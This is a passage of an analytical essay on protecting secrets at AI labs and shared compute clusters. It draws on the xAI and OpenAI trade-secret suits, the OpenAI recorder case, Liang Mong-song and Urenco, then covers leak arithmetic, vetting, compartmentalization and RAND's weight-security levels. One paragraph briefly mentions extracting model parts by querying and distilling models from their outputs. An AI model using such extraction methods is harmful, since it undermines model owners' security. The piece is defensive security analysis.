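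xAI describes unusually direct evidence against Li. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports the company's claims that he confessed in two meetings in August and in a handwritten note, and that he then gave xAI his devices and permission to search them, but had changed the password to an important account a week earlier. Li's case appears not to have produced a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that a criminal inquiry was under way by September 2025, when his lawyer warned that parts of a court order might force him to incriminate himself.

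The judge, Rita Lin, issued that order anyway, with some changes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three working days to surrender his devices, accounts and passwords for a forensic search. It also barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential files in his possession were gone. For a few weeks, this restricted him more than a non-compete would have, although California forbids non-competes. But once a technician had deleted the files, xAI could not keep him out of work because of what he remembered about training Grok, its chatbot.

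OpenAI withdrew its offer, and xAI sued OpenAI as well. By then eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in a single summer, and xAI accused two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code or other internal files. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her describing allegations about OpenAI's own conduct as "notably absent" from it. Tishler points out that xAI's early win against Li had weakened this second case, because Li never started work at OpenAI and so could hardly have used anything there.

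xAI then tried a narrower claim about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to hear how xAI did it. Lin dismissed this claim too, on 15 June, and xAI cannot refile it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She wrote that ruling otherwise could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

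That reasoning is sensible as employment law, but it leaves a wide gap. In a job talk, a specialist spends an hour explaining to a rival's specialists what worked. The rival can learn from the talk without asking for a secret or even hiring the speaker.

Tishler doubts that anyone could prove a company had used what it heard, since developers themselves can't trace a model's abilities back to particular choices. Her best precedent is *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars. An expert testified that nobody could have independently built what the rival demonstrated ten weeks after the employee left, and the judge accepted this as evidence of copying. But AI companies release new abilities all the time, and DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months, so an honest competitor can be nearly as fast as one that copies.

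The companies are still suing each other. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, and around the same week OpenAI asked a judge to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

### The recorder in the conference room

The most recent case involves an employee who still worked at the company. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*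 (2026) describes the allegations.

Cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several days before the discovery, although he was not authorized to enter it. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October he went in and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag left in another room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that he had used a workplace search tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) describes court filings in which prosecutors said that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for his wife and son.

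The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty, and no trial has tested the allegations. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. If the allegations are true, the recorder would have collected ideas and intentions, which controls on copying files do not protect. OpenAI found the recorder within about two days of its installation, whereas officials learned of Khan's walks around the brain box with a writing pad only years after they happened.

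### Liang Mong-song's lawful moves

Secrets are harder to protect when the person leaving takes no files and breaks no rule. Liang Mong-song was a leading research manager at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He resigned in February 2009 after about 17 years. His contract barred him from working for a competitor for two years, and he spent that time teaching, partly at a Korean university with close ties to Samsung. In July 2011, five months after the restriction ended, he joined Samsung's chip business.

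TSMC sued, mostly over what Liang knew, and had experts compare the two companies' chips to show that Samsung's were coming to resemble its own. In August 2015 Taiwan's supreme court upheld an order that forbade him to disclose TSMC's secrets or to work for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had already started mass production of 14-nanometre chips, ahead of TSMC's equivalent.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which had struggled for years with the older 28-nanometre generation. By the end of 2019 SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips. Liang offered to resign in a letter of December 2020, though he stayed, and wrote in it that the company had gone from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years. In 2023 a 7-nanometre SMIC chip was found in a Huawei phone, despite American export controls meant to prevent this.

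As with Khan, Liang may not account for all of the progress. Samsung already had a strong research staff, SMIC had state money and imported machines, and Liang credited the work of more than 2,000 engineers. A company that is about to improve is also more likely to attract a famous manager. But Liang led two catch-up programmes in a row, which is hard to attribute to luck, and the effect was large enough to matter to governments.

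Liang also carried different knowledge from Khan. Khan knew about metals and needed drawings for the rest, whereas Liang knew how to run the whole process. That made him more like Zippe, but chipmaking is far too big for one person to rebuild, so he needed an organisation that already had most of the parts. An AI research director who moves to a well-funded rival would be in the same position but could work faster. Liang took about two years to bring out SMIC's new generation, while an AI company with enough chips can try a new training method in weeks.

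### The chance of at least one leak

The risk of a leak grows with turnover. If each person who leaves independently passes the secret on with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* leavers keep it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 500 people hold a secret, a fifth of them leave each year, and one leaver in a hundred passes it on, then *n* is 100 and the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance of a leak within a year is therefore about 63 percent. These rates are only illustrative. The one-fifth departure rate matches SignalFire's figures for Meta, but nobody has measured how many leavers pass secrets on.

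| People who know | Share leaving per year | Share of leavers who pass it on | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | 10% | 1% | 39% |
| 50 | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| 500 | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 500 | 20% | 5% | 99% |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of leaks, which is the product of the three rates. Halving turnover helps about as much as halving the chance that a leaver talks. If the work allows it, telling 50 people instead of 500 helps far more than any retention bonus could.

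The one-in-a-hundred figure could be much too low. Of the eight people who left xAI for OpenAI, xAI accuses two of taking files. If a quarter of all leavers did so, four departures would give a 68 percent chance of a leak. A quarter is surely too high for the industry, since this group is known only because xAI sued, and the allegations are unproved. But the formula covers only deliberate disclosure of the secret. An owner afraid of losing a lead might also count job talks and knowledge of which experiments fail, and would then have to put *p* well above 1 percent.

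The formula also treats departures as independent, which they aren't. When a team leaves together, its members probably all keep quiet or all talk, so a leak is somewhat less likely than the formula gives but worse if it happens. Some people also leak while still employed. Ding's first uploads came about nineteen months before he resigned, and by Veerman's account, Khan was asking for photographs months before he flew home.

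A leak matters only while the secret is still valuable. If an AI method stays valuable for six months, 50 people from the group of 500 leave in that time, rather than the 100 who leave in a year, and the chance of a leak falls from 63 to 39 percent. If a centrifuge design stays valuable for twenty years, and one in twenty of the 500 people who know it leaves each year, 500 people leave over that period. Even if only one in a thousand of them finds a buyer, the chance of a leak is again 39 percent. Urenco's staff could have changed employers far less often than OpenAI's without making its designs any safer, because the designs had to stay secret for so much longer.

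## Vetting: who is allowed in

The owners of a secret can lower the chance of a leak by telling fewer people or by choosing people who will keep it. Vetting, the second approach, can mean a one-time background check, a security clearance, exclusion by nationality, or continuing review. The Dutch did the first two badly for Khan and neglected the others.

### Four kinds of vetting

A background check covers a person's past and is usually done before the job starts. The BVD's simple check on Khan in 1972 found nothing, and a longer inquiry would probably have found nothing either, because apart from Dalyell's rumour about letters from Belgium, there is no sign that Khan had done anything wrong by then.

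NATO's rules on atomic information, printed in Tractatenblad (2020), guard against colleagues' tendency to treat a security clearance as permission to see everything. Nobody may see such information merely because of "rank, appointment, or security clearance". They must also be a national of a member state and need the information for their duties. Khan's nationality alone would have excluded him.

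The Urenco governments agreed on equivalent secrecy grades for documents. The interim agreement in the Tractatenblad of 1970 lists the Dutch *geheim*, the German *Geheim* and the British *secret* as equivalents. But each state cleared its own people, so German officials had to trust that the Dutch had thoroughly vetted anyone at Almelo with a Dutch clearance.

Exclusion by nationality depends only on a person's passport. NATO's exclusion is absolute, while Urenco's rule only required asking the Joint Committee. The deemed-export rule in American export law is similar. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence.

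The Dutch never asked the committee about Khan, so his case can't show that a nationality rule fails when applied. It's less certain that asking would have stopped him. In 1972 Pakistan was an American ally, and the three governments might well have approved a metallurgist for low-grade work. A request for the Almelo posting would have reached them in the autumn of 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test, and the Germans would have learned from it that a Pakistani was about to translate their design. The governments seem much more likely to have refused then, though officials may have been slow to see Pakistan as a risk even in the later 1970s.

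Continuing review means checking people again during their employment. By Khan's own later account, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in 1974, after the Indian test. If that is right, no check in 1972 could have found the motive, because he didn't have it yet. *The Khan Affair* counts the lack of any review after the test among the Dutch failures. That criticism is fair, but the test affected every Pakistani engineer in Europe, and nearly all of them did nothing about it. The test was a good reason to interview Khan and look at what he was working on, but it would not have justified accusing him.

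### Loyalty and proliferation

The Urenco governments wanted both to protect centrifuge secrets and to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a single check could not serve both aims. The preamble in Laka's *Treaty of Almelo* (1970) mentions them separately, as a "common classification policy" for the centrifuge and as the three governments' policies against the spread of nuclear weapons. To protect secrets, officials had to judge whether a person would betray them, but to stop proliferation they had to judge whether the person's knowledge would help another state build a bomb, however honest the person was.

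An employee can be loyal and still spread sensitive knowledge. Zippe had already shown this when he left the Soviet Union lawfully with his knowledge of the centrifuge. A loyal Khan who finished his contract and went home to a university job would also have taken useful knowledge to Pakistan. The British file records that the guidance on classification conflicted with the guidance on proliferation, and *The Khan Affair* concludes that nobody could have relied on clearances to manage proliferation. A committee that had to consent to each outside national could at least have considered both loyalty and proliferation.

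If the owners of an AI cluster want to keep a dangerous ability from certain people or groups, they would also have to consider where an honest researcher will work next. Clearance officers don't normally consider this.

### What studies of insiders found

Much of the research on insiders consists of case studies of failures. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) draws its cases from intelligence agencies, armies, banks and casinos as well as nuclear sites. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

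Past cases suggest that vetting is unreliable protection against insiders. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted, long-serving employee. Criminals can also coerce loyal staff. In the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, thieves held the families of two managers hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. The bank required two managers to open the vault together, but the thieves had coerced both.

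Warning signs after hiring were common, and colleagues mostly ignored them. Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombing to his peers and supervisors for years. Two offices of a counter-terrorism task force knew of his emails to a foreign extremist, and each thought the other was monitoring them. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. A study of computer sabotage by insiders found that 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand.

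That last figure covers only people who turned out to be guilty, so it does not show how many harmless employees also worry their coworkers. The guide as a whole has a similar limitation. Bunn and Sagan chose its cases for their lessons, and nobody has a full list of incidents from which to calculate rates, though they say that serious insider problems are relatively rare. Most of the cases also involve violence, sabotage or the theft of objects, which leave traces that a copied idea does not. American defence researchers acknowledge in *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats* that significant gaps remain after some 35 years of studies.

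Bunn and Sagan don't recommend sorting guards by religion, though one of the cases seems to support exclusion by group. After Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, sent troops against Sikh separatists in June 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing one community from her house. Two Sikh guards killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for purely political reasons. The officials' suggestion was also narrower than a ban, since the guards would have kept their jobs but lost their access to her.

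### The arithmetic of rare spies

Suppose a cluster employs 2,000 people, two of whom are disloyal. A screen that flags 80 percent of disloyal staff and 5 percent of loyal staff will flag, on average, 1.6 disloyal people (0.8 × 2) and about 100 loyal ones (0.05 × 1,998). About one flagged person in 63 is disloyal, and the screen has a 36 percent chance of missing at least one of the two disloyal people.

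The 5 percent figure is probably generous. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for lie detectors, with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 innocent people, or 16 percent. A stricter threshold would cut the innocent failures to 39, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The table applies those rates to the cluster.

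| Screen | Disloyal staff flagged, of 2 | Loyal staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |
| The same, then an independent second screen of equal quality | 1.3 | 5 | 20% |
| Sensitive lie detector | 1.6 | 320 | 0.5% |
| Strict lie detector | 0.4 | 8 | 5% |

The harm from a hundred false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. If each flag leads to a week of discreet checking, two investigators can clear the whole list in a year. If it leads to suspension, the cluster loses a twentieth of its staff to catch one or two people. If the screen were repeated every year and its errors were independent, 19 percent of loyal staff would be flagged at least once in four years. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with relatives abroad.

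Security staff can also stop trusting their alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores weapons-grade uranium. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

Specific evidence changes the estimated chance that someone is disloyal far more than a better questionnaire could. If one loyal employee in 10,000 would ever ask a colleague to photograph secret drawings at home, and 80 percent of disloyal ones would, then among the same 2,000 people an average of 1.6 disloyal employees and 0.2 loyal ones would ask. Someone who asked would be disloyal nearly nine times in ten. These rates are invented, but Veerman had this kind of evidence in mid-1975, and it was stronger than anything a file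 search could have found.

### Screening at AI companies since 2025

The leading AI companies have begun to hire people to watch their staff. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites data from Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, showing that Anthropic recruited for 33 insider-threat positions in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and OpenAI for 22, up from 9. In early 2024 OpenAI asked for insider-risk investigators with three years' experience. It now asks for eight years and a US government clearance, and pays a salary of up to $500,000.

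Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic from the American intelligence services. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it wrote that it expects more applicants "under false identities" and that states and competitors could pressure its current employees. An ordinary background check is a good defence against false identities but nearly useless against pressure on an employee who was honest when hired.

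It's hard to tell how thorough any of this vetting is. The companies describe it only in general terms, and Huxiu adds that security teams have no veto. Former OpenAI staff are sceptical. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people who describe warnings to the company's leaders since before 2022. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

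The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, illustrates what different kinds of vetting could catch, though no court has yet ruled on the allegations. He had previously worked at Meta (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*), so a check in 2025 would have found a respectable career. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). If the prosecutors are right, the signs came later. AsiaOne describes regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, and searches on an internal tool for which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Only continuing review could have picked those up, and each also has an innocent explanation, because engineers often get job offers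 and staff routinely use internal search tools.

Governments have mostly encouraged the companies without compelling them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to help AI developers protect themselves against insider threats and other dangers. No government seems to have made vetting compulsory for AI staff in general.

Two US senators want to restrict who can access the national laboratories, some of which do AI research. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports a June letter from Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, who cited about 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal jobs at the laboratories in fiscal year 2025 and 1,300 on long research assignments. The senators also asked how the laboratories account for China's National Intelligence Law, which they said obliges citizens to help the intelligence services on request. Their GATE Act,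 introduced in March 2025, would restrict access for nationals of adversary countries.

### How many people a nationality rule would exclude

MacroPolo uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for nationality. By that rough measure, a cluster in America that barred Chinese nationals would turn away up to about two-fifths of the leading researchers working in the country, and one that hired only Americans would turn away more than three-fifths. The true shares are probably lower because many of these researchers have since become American citizens. AI Frontiers points out that the number of Chinese-trained researchers might make it impossible to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people such a project would want.

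Urenco could exclude outside nationals with little loss because its three industrial member countries had enough metallurgists, and excluding one would have made little difference to FDO. A partnership of mid-sized states could also reduce its losses by treating every member's citizens as insiders, as Urenco did, but it would still lose the Chinese and Indian researchers who already live in those states.

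A list of adversary countries would shut out fewer people, but it would have missed the two men most relevant here. Pakistan was a US ally when FDO hired Khan, and Saudi Arabia is a US partner now. Such a list reflects the politics of the time it is written, but someone who joins at thirty may know secrets for decades. Checking nationality also wouldn't identify someone who plans to take files to a better-paid job across town, as xAI accuses two of its former engineers of doing.

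### What suspicion costs

The most damaging mistake was probably the American treatment of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government took away his clearance over alleged communist links. It then kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him leave for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. Nobody has proved that he was disloyal before 1950, and he might have gone home anyway, but the government's treatment of him helped to bring about the loss of know-how to China that officials had feared.

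Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, spent nine months in solitary confinement after prosecutors charged him in 1999 with mishandling nuclear secrets. They never proved espionage, and the judge apologised to him. Lee had copied highly classified files, which he said was to back them up. Bunn and Sagan list him among insiders who may have meant no harm, which suggests that investigators were right to look into the copying but misread his intent.

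The China Initiative was a much larger experiment, which the US Department of Justice started in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and ended in February 2022 after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases by December 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been found guilty. Many of the later cases were about undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, after a year.

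In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin academics in the United States. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. The team also used the affiliations on published papers to count departures. The number of Chinese-origin scientists who gave up American posts rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and by 2021 two-thirds of those who left went to China.

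These numbers don't isolate the effect of the prosecutions. Departures were already rising before 2018, the pandemic hit during the period studied, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs every year. People who feel threatened are also more likely to answer a survey about threats. Still, departures rose faster after 2018, and the survey answers are consistent with that. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (2023) that the initiative also harmed Chinese researchers who had collaborated with Americans, lowering the quality of their work. Someone whose main goal is to slow China down could count that as a success.

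None of these studies covers AI companies, which pay far more than universities and have kept most of their Chinese-born researchers so far. A company might therefore lose fewer researchers than a university would if it treated staff with suspicion, but a shared cluster on public-sector pay probably wouldn't have that advantage.

### How strict to be

Advocates of strict vetting can argue that wrongly rejecting an applicant does less harm than hiring a thief. The rejected applicant finds another job within weeks, but Urenco's governments could never undo the theft of their centrifuge designs. This argument is strong for secrets that stay dangerous, as some model weights do, but weaker for training methods that soon become outdated, whose owners may lose more from slow hiring than from a leak.

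They also argue that nationality matters even for perfectly loyal people, because a state can threaten relatives under its power. This seems right, and it is a better reason for caution than guesses about a person's sympathies. But it also applies to a naturalised citizen whose parents still live in that state, and it doesn't apply to a foreigner whose whole family has left. Interviewers can therefore assess the risk better by asking about relatives, debts and property abroad than by relying on nationality.

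Strict vetting would be less of a burden if only a few people needed it. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that the harshest measures in RAND's scheme would affect only small groups who work directly on the frontier models. That argument is persuasive for weights but less so for algorithmic insights, because the people who need to know them are the researchers the cluster most needs, and they have other offers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted in the same article that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

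Opponents of strict vetting also worry that managers will use it against critics. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". They had accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that it fired them for speaking out, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Veerman's case is clearer, since he lost his job after reporting a real spy. If the host state of a shared cluster could withdraw clearances on its own, it could also remove another member's staff without giving a reason. A right of appeal to a panel from all the member states would reduce that risk, but the panel would have to see the evidence, which intelligence services are very reluctant to show to foreigners.

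Time may limit vetting more than principle does. A full government background check can take months or even years, as AI Frontiers notes, and many AI staff stay in a job for only about four years. If the check takes a year, the cluster's operator must either pay the new hire to wait or start them on work that isn't secret. The second option is more sensible, but it requires that newcomers can do useful work without seeing the rest of the cluster. Some checks begun now would still be unfinished when EFAI, the European laboratory in Paris, starts work next year.

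## Compartmentalization: limiting what each person can see

However carefully an employer vets its staff, it will sometimes trust the wrong person, and compartmentalization limits how much that person can take. It requires staff to have both a clearance and a need to know before they see a document. A cleared metallurgist at a centrifuge laboratory has no need to know how the bearings work, so whoever keeps the bearing drawings should turn the metallurgist away. A need to know comes from a task and should end when the task does, even though the person's clearance lasts for years.

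### Jobs that cross compartments

Need-to-know rules depend on managers thinking about access when they assign work. Khan's days in the brain box at Almelo broke the rule, but his translating arguably didn't, since the task required access to the German design. UCN could have kept the design from him only by giving the job to someone else, such as a German.

Edward Snowden also had a job of this kind. He was a cleared system administrator working for a contractor when he copied a large collection of files from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Administrators keep files available for the people who may read them, so they can often open files they have no reason to read. AI laboratories have many such jobs, from running the storage systems to finding out why another team's training run crashed. A small company may have no compartments, and xAI apparently had none when Xuechen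 Li joined its first twenty or so engineers.

### The sealed centrifuge

From the 1990s Urenco and its governments went further and kept the design of the centrifuges from the people who ran them. They did this through black-box arrangements, contracts under which an operator uses a machine without access to its design. In 2003 Urenco moved its centrifuge designs into a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). Areva, the French state-owned nuclear company, then bought half of ETC because it wanted centrifuges to replace an old plant that used about fifty times as much electricity.

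The Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2006), a set of answers to members of parliament, describes how this works at Areva's new plant at Tricastin in southern France:

1. ETC makes the centrifuges in Almelo, as a few large modules.
2. ETC ships the modules to France, where its own staff assemble them into complete machines and seal them.
3. The sealed machines go into the cascades and start up under ETC's supervision.
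4. Areva's subsidiary runs the plant, and ETC gives it only the operating information it needs to do so safely and reliably.
5. If a machine needs maintenance, ETC does the work.

Paul Dawson, an ETC official, told a conference in 2005 that the interesting things in a centrifuge plant were "inside the covers of the machines" and that Areva would not see them. *François Fillon visite l'usine Georges-Besse2 au Tricastin* (2009), a press release from the French anti-nuclear group Réseau "Sortir du nucléaire", reprints the article from the trade newsletter NuclearFuel that reported his remarks. The same rule covers Urenco's own plants, so an operator in Almelo is not supposed to know how the machines in the next hall work inside.

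Three treaties allowed these plants to go ahead outside the original consortium.

| Treaty | Plant | Who makes and opens the machines | Who runs the plant | Who reports a loss of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1992 | Eunice, New Mexico | ETC | Urenco's American subsidiary | The US regulator tells the agency of the three Urenco states |
| Cardiff, 2005 | Tricastin, France | ETC | A subsidiary of Areva | Each state's agency tells the other agencies and a joint committee |
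| Paris, 2011 | Eagle Rock, Idaho (never built) | ETC | Areva | The American and European agencies tell each other, with an exception for the Europeans |

The treaties mostly regulate who may know what and leave black-box sealing to commercial contracts. Neither the Cardiff nor the Paris text contains the phrase "black box". The Washington agreement, published in the German law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) with the *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), restricts classified information to people authorised by the American regulator or an agency of one of the Urenco states.

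The Cardiff treaty, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), is stricter. To see anything graded confidential or above, a person needs a clearance of the right grade and a need to know. The treaty also bars nationals of other countries unless a committee of the four governments agrees unanimously. The Dutch broke this rule with Khan, and the governments had now published it.

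Owning part of ETC doesn't entitle a shareholder to see its secrets either. Under the treaty, each state's security agency manages clearances, supervises classified contracts and investigates possible leaks, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Remiller, 2005), a report to the French National Assembly.

If a leak happens, or if an agency reasonably suspects one, the Cardiff treaty requires the agency to inform its partners promptly, investigate, and report what it has changed to prevent another. The Treaty of Almelo did not require a report on such changes. As under Almelo, only the state where the leak happened can prosecute. The Cardiff treaty has no clause suspending a partner that loses secrets or fails to report the loss.

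The Paris agreement (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations*, 2012) does not require the Europeans to tell the Americans about a leak of information that did not originate in the United States. The European design could therefore have leaked in Europe without the American regulator hearing of it.

One unusual compartment in the Paris agreement separates the centrifuge makers from data on their own machines. Under American law, data from an enrichment plant in Idaho would have been an American nuclear secret from the start, but ETC needed it to keep the machines running well. The governments agreed that ETC would first write a guide to every reading and fault it expected. An American citizen at the plant would compare the data with the guide and send only what matched. Anything unexpected would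 stay in the United States while American officials asked the Europeans to prove that they already knew it, without showing them the data. If the reading was new to the Europeans, ETC would not receive it, even if it revealed a fault in ETC's design.

### What the seal leaves open

In practice the black boxes are not completely closed. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, report that ETC had shared some design information with nuclear regulators, who had to know that the plants were safe, and with people who built the machines on site. In the United States that meant a small number of staff at the regulator and at Urenco's subsidiary. Under the French licence, ETC also promised all the know-how needed to design, build and operate the rest of the plant, according to Pintat (2005), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, a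 report to the French Senate.

Sealing the centrifuges would have done little to stop Khan. It hides the design from the people who run the machines, but his employer, FDO, worked on developing them. A sealed plant at Almelo would have given him less to see during his posting there, and fewer people anywhere would have held the drawings. But the reports he took home from Amsterdam explained how to make the parts, and a manufacturer needs those reports even if the finished machines are sealed.

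A black box also doesn't control what its user does with the product. The Dutch government told parliament that a licence limits the French plant to 6 percent enrichment, and inspectors check the uranium. Urenco's owners have different rights. *Ontwikkelingen Urenco Verenigd Koninkrijk* (Berendsen, 2026), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister, explains that when the company began, Britain reserved the right to use Urenco's technology for national defence. Britain has now asked Urenco to help it produce reactor fuel for defence purposes, and Urenco has to cooperate. The Dutch could not refuse on the ground that they had wanted a civilian company.

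Hiding a design also doesn't stop a determined state from inventing its own. Russia built three centrifuge plants in China in the 1990s under the same arrangement, and the Chinese operators did not see the components even when a machine came out of service. In 2013 China announced that it was running centrifuges it had developed itself. China had worked on centrifuges for decades, and Kemp's history of the technology suggests that it didn't need a leak, though there may have been one.

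### Technical limits at an AI facility

In AI, the closest equivalent to a sealed centrifuge is a model that people can use only through a restricted interface. Users send text and get text back, and only the operator's software has access to the weights. Member states of a shared cluster and most of its staff could use its models this way without holding a copy. Recent Nvidia chips keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, so even a server's administrator can't read them.

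Sealing a model protects its secrets less well than sealing a centrifuge in one respect, because the model's output reveals more. Enriched uranium reveals almost nothing about the centrifuge that made it, but a model's answers can be used to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by querying it. Sella Nevo of RAND told the magazine that nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. Sealing a model does have the advantage that whoever runs the interface can record every request and refuse some of them, whereas ETC has no say in where the uranium goes.

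Splitting the work among teams is harder. One team could choose the training data, another design the model and a third run the reinforcement learning. Patel and Han found that the gains from data and from training recipes are mostly independent. This suggests that the teams could do good work without knowing each other's methods, but it also makes one team's methods worth stealing on their own. Somebody also has to put the parts together. The Dutch explanatory note in Rosenthal's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011) describes a principle under which a collection of secrets generally gets a higher classification than its parts. A cluster's operators could apply this principle to people by counting everything an engineer has seen, on past teams as well as the current one.

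Requiring two people to approve sensitive access makes theft by one person much harder. The NSA introduced such a rule after the Snowden leaks, according to AI Frontiers. If one employee in a hundred would misuse access, and nobody can choose their own approver, both people in a pair would be dishonest in only about one in 10,000 requests. That estimate is a best case because it assumes approvers check each request. Busy people often click "yes" without reading, which gives a dishonest colleague the same opportunity as before.

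Limits on outgoing data make model weights slow to steal because the files are so large. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes 93 days to send instead of a couple of hours, which gives security staff time to notice. The same limit would let a million lines of code through in about five minutes, and it would not stop someone who remembers a training method. Limiting a busy service's total traffic is also hard, because a model that writes 250 billion tokens a day sends out about a terabyte of text. The operator therefore has to set limits for each user and connection.

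### RAND's levels and what companies say they do

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights, and many people still use it. Each level describes the attackers that a laboratory at that level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
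| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state intelligence services |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people or more |

According to Belfield, no company met level 3 at the time. Nevo later clarified that only projects that must withstand a top state's best efforts need level 5, and a shared cluster producing the world's most capable models would probably be one.

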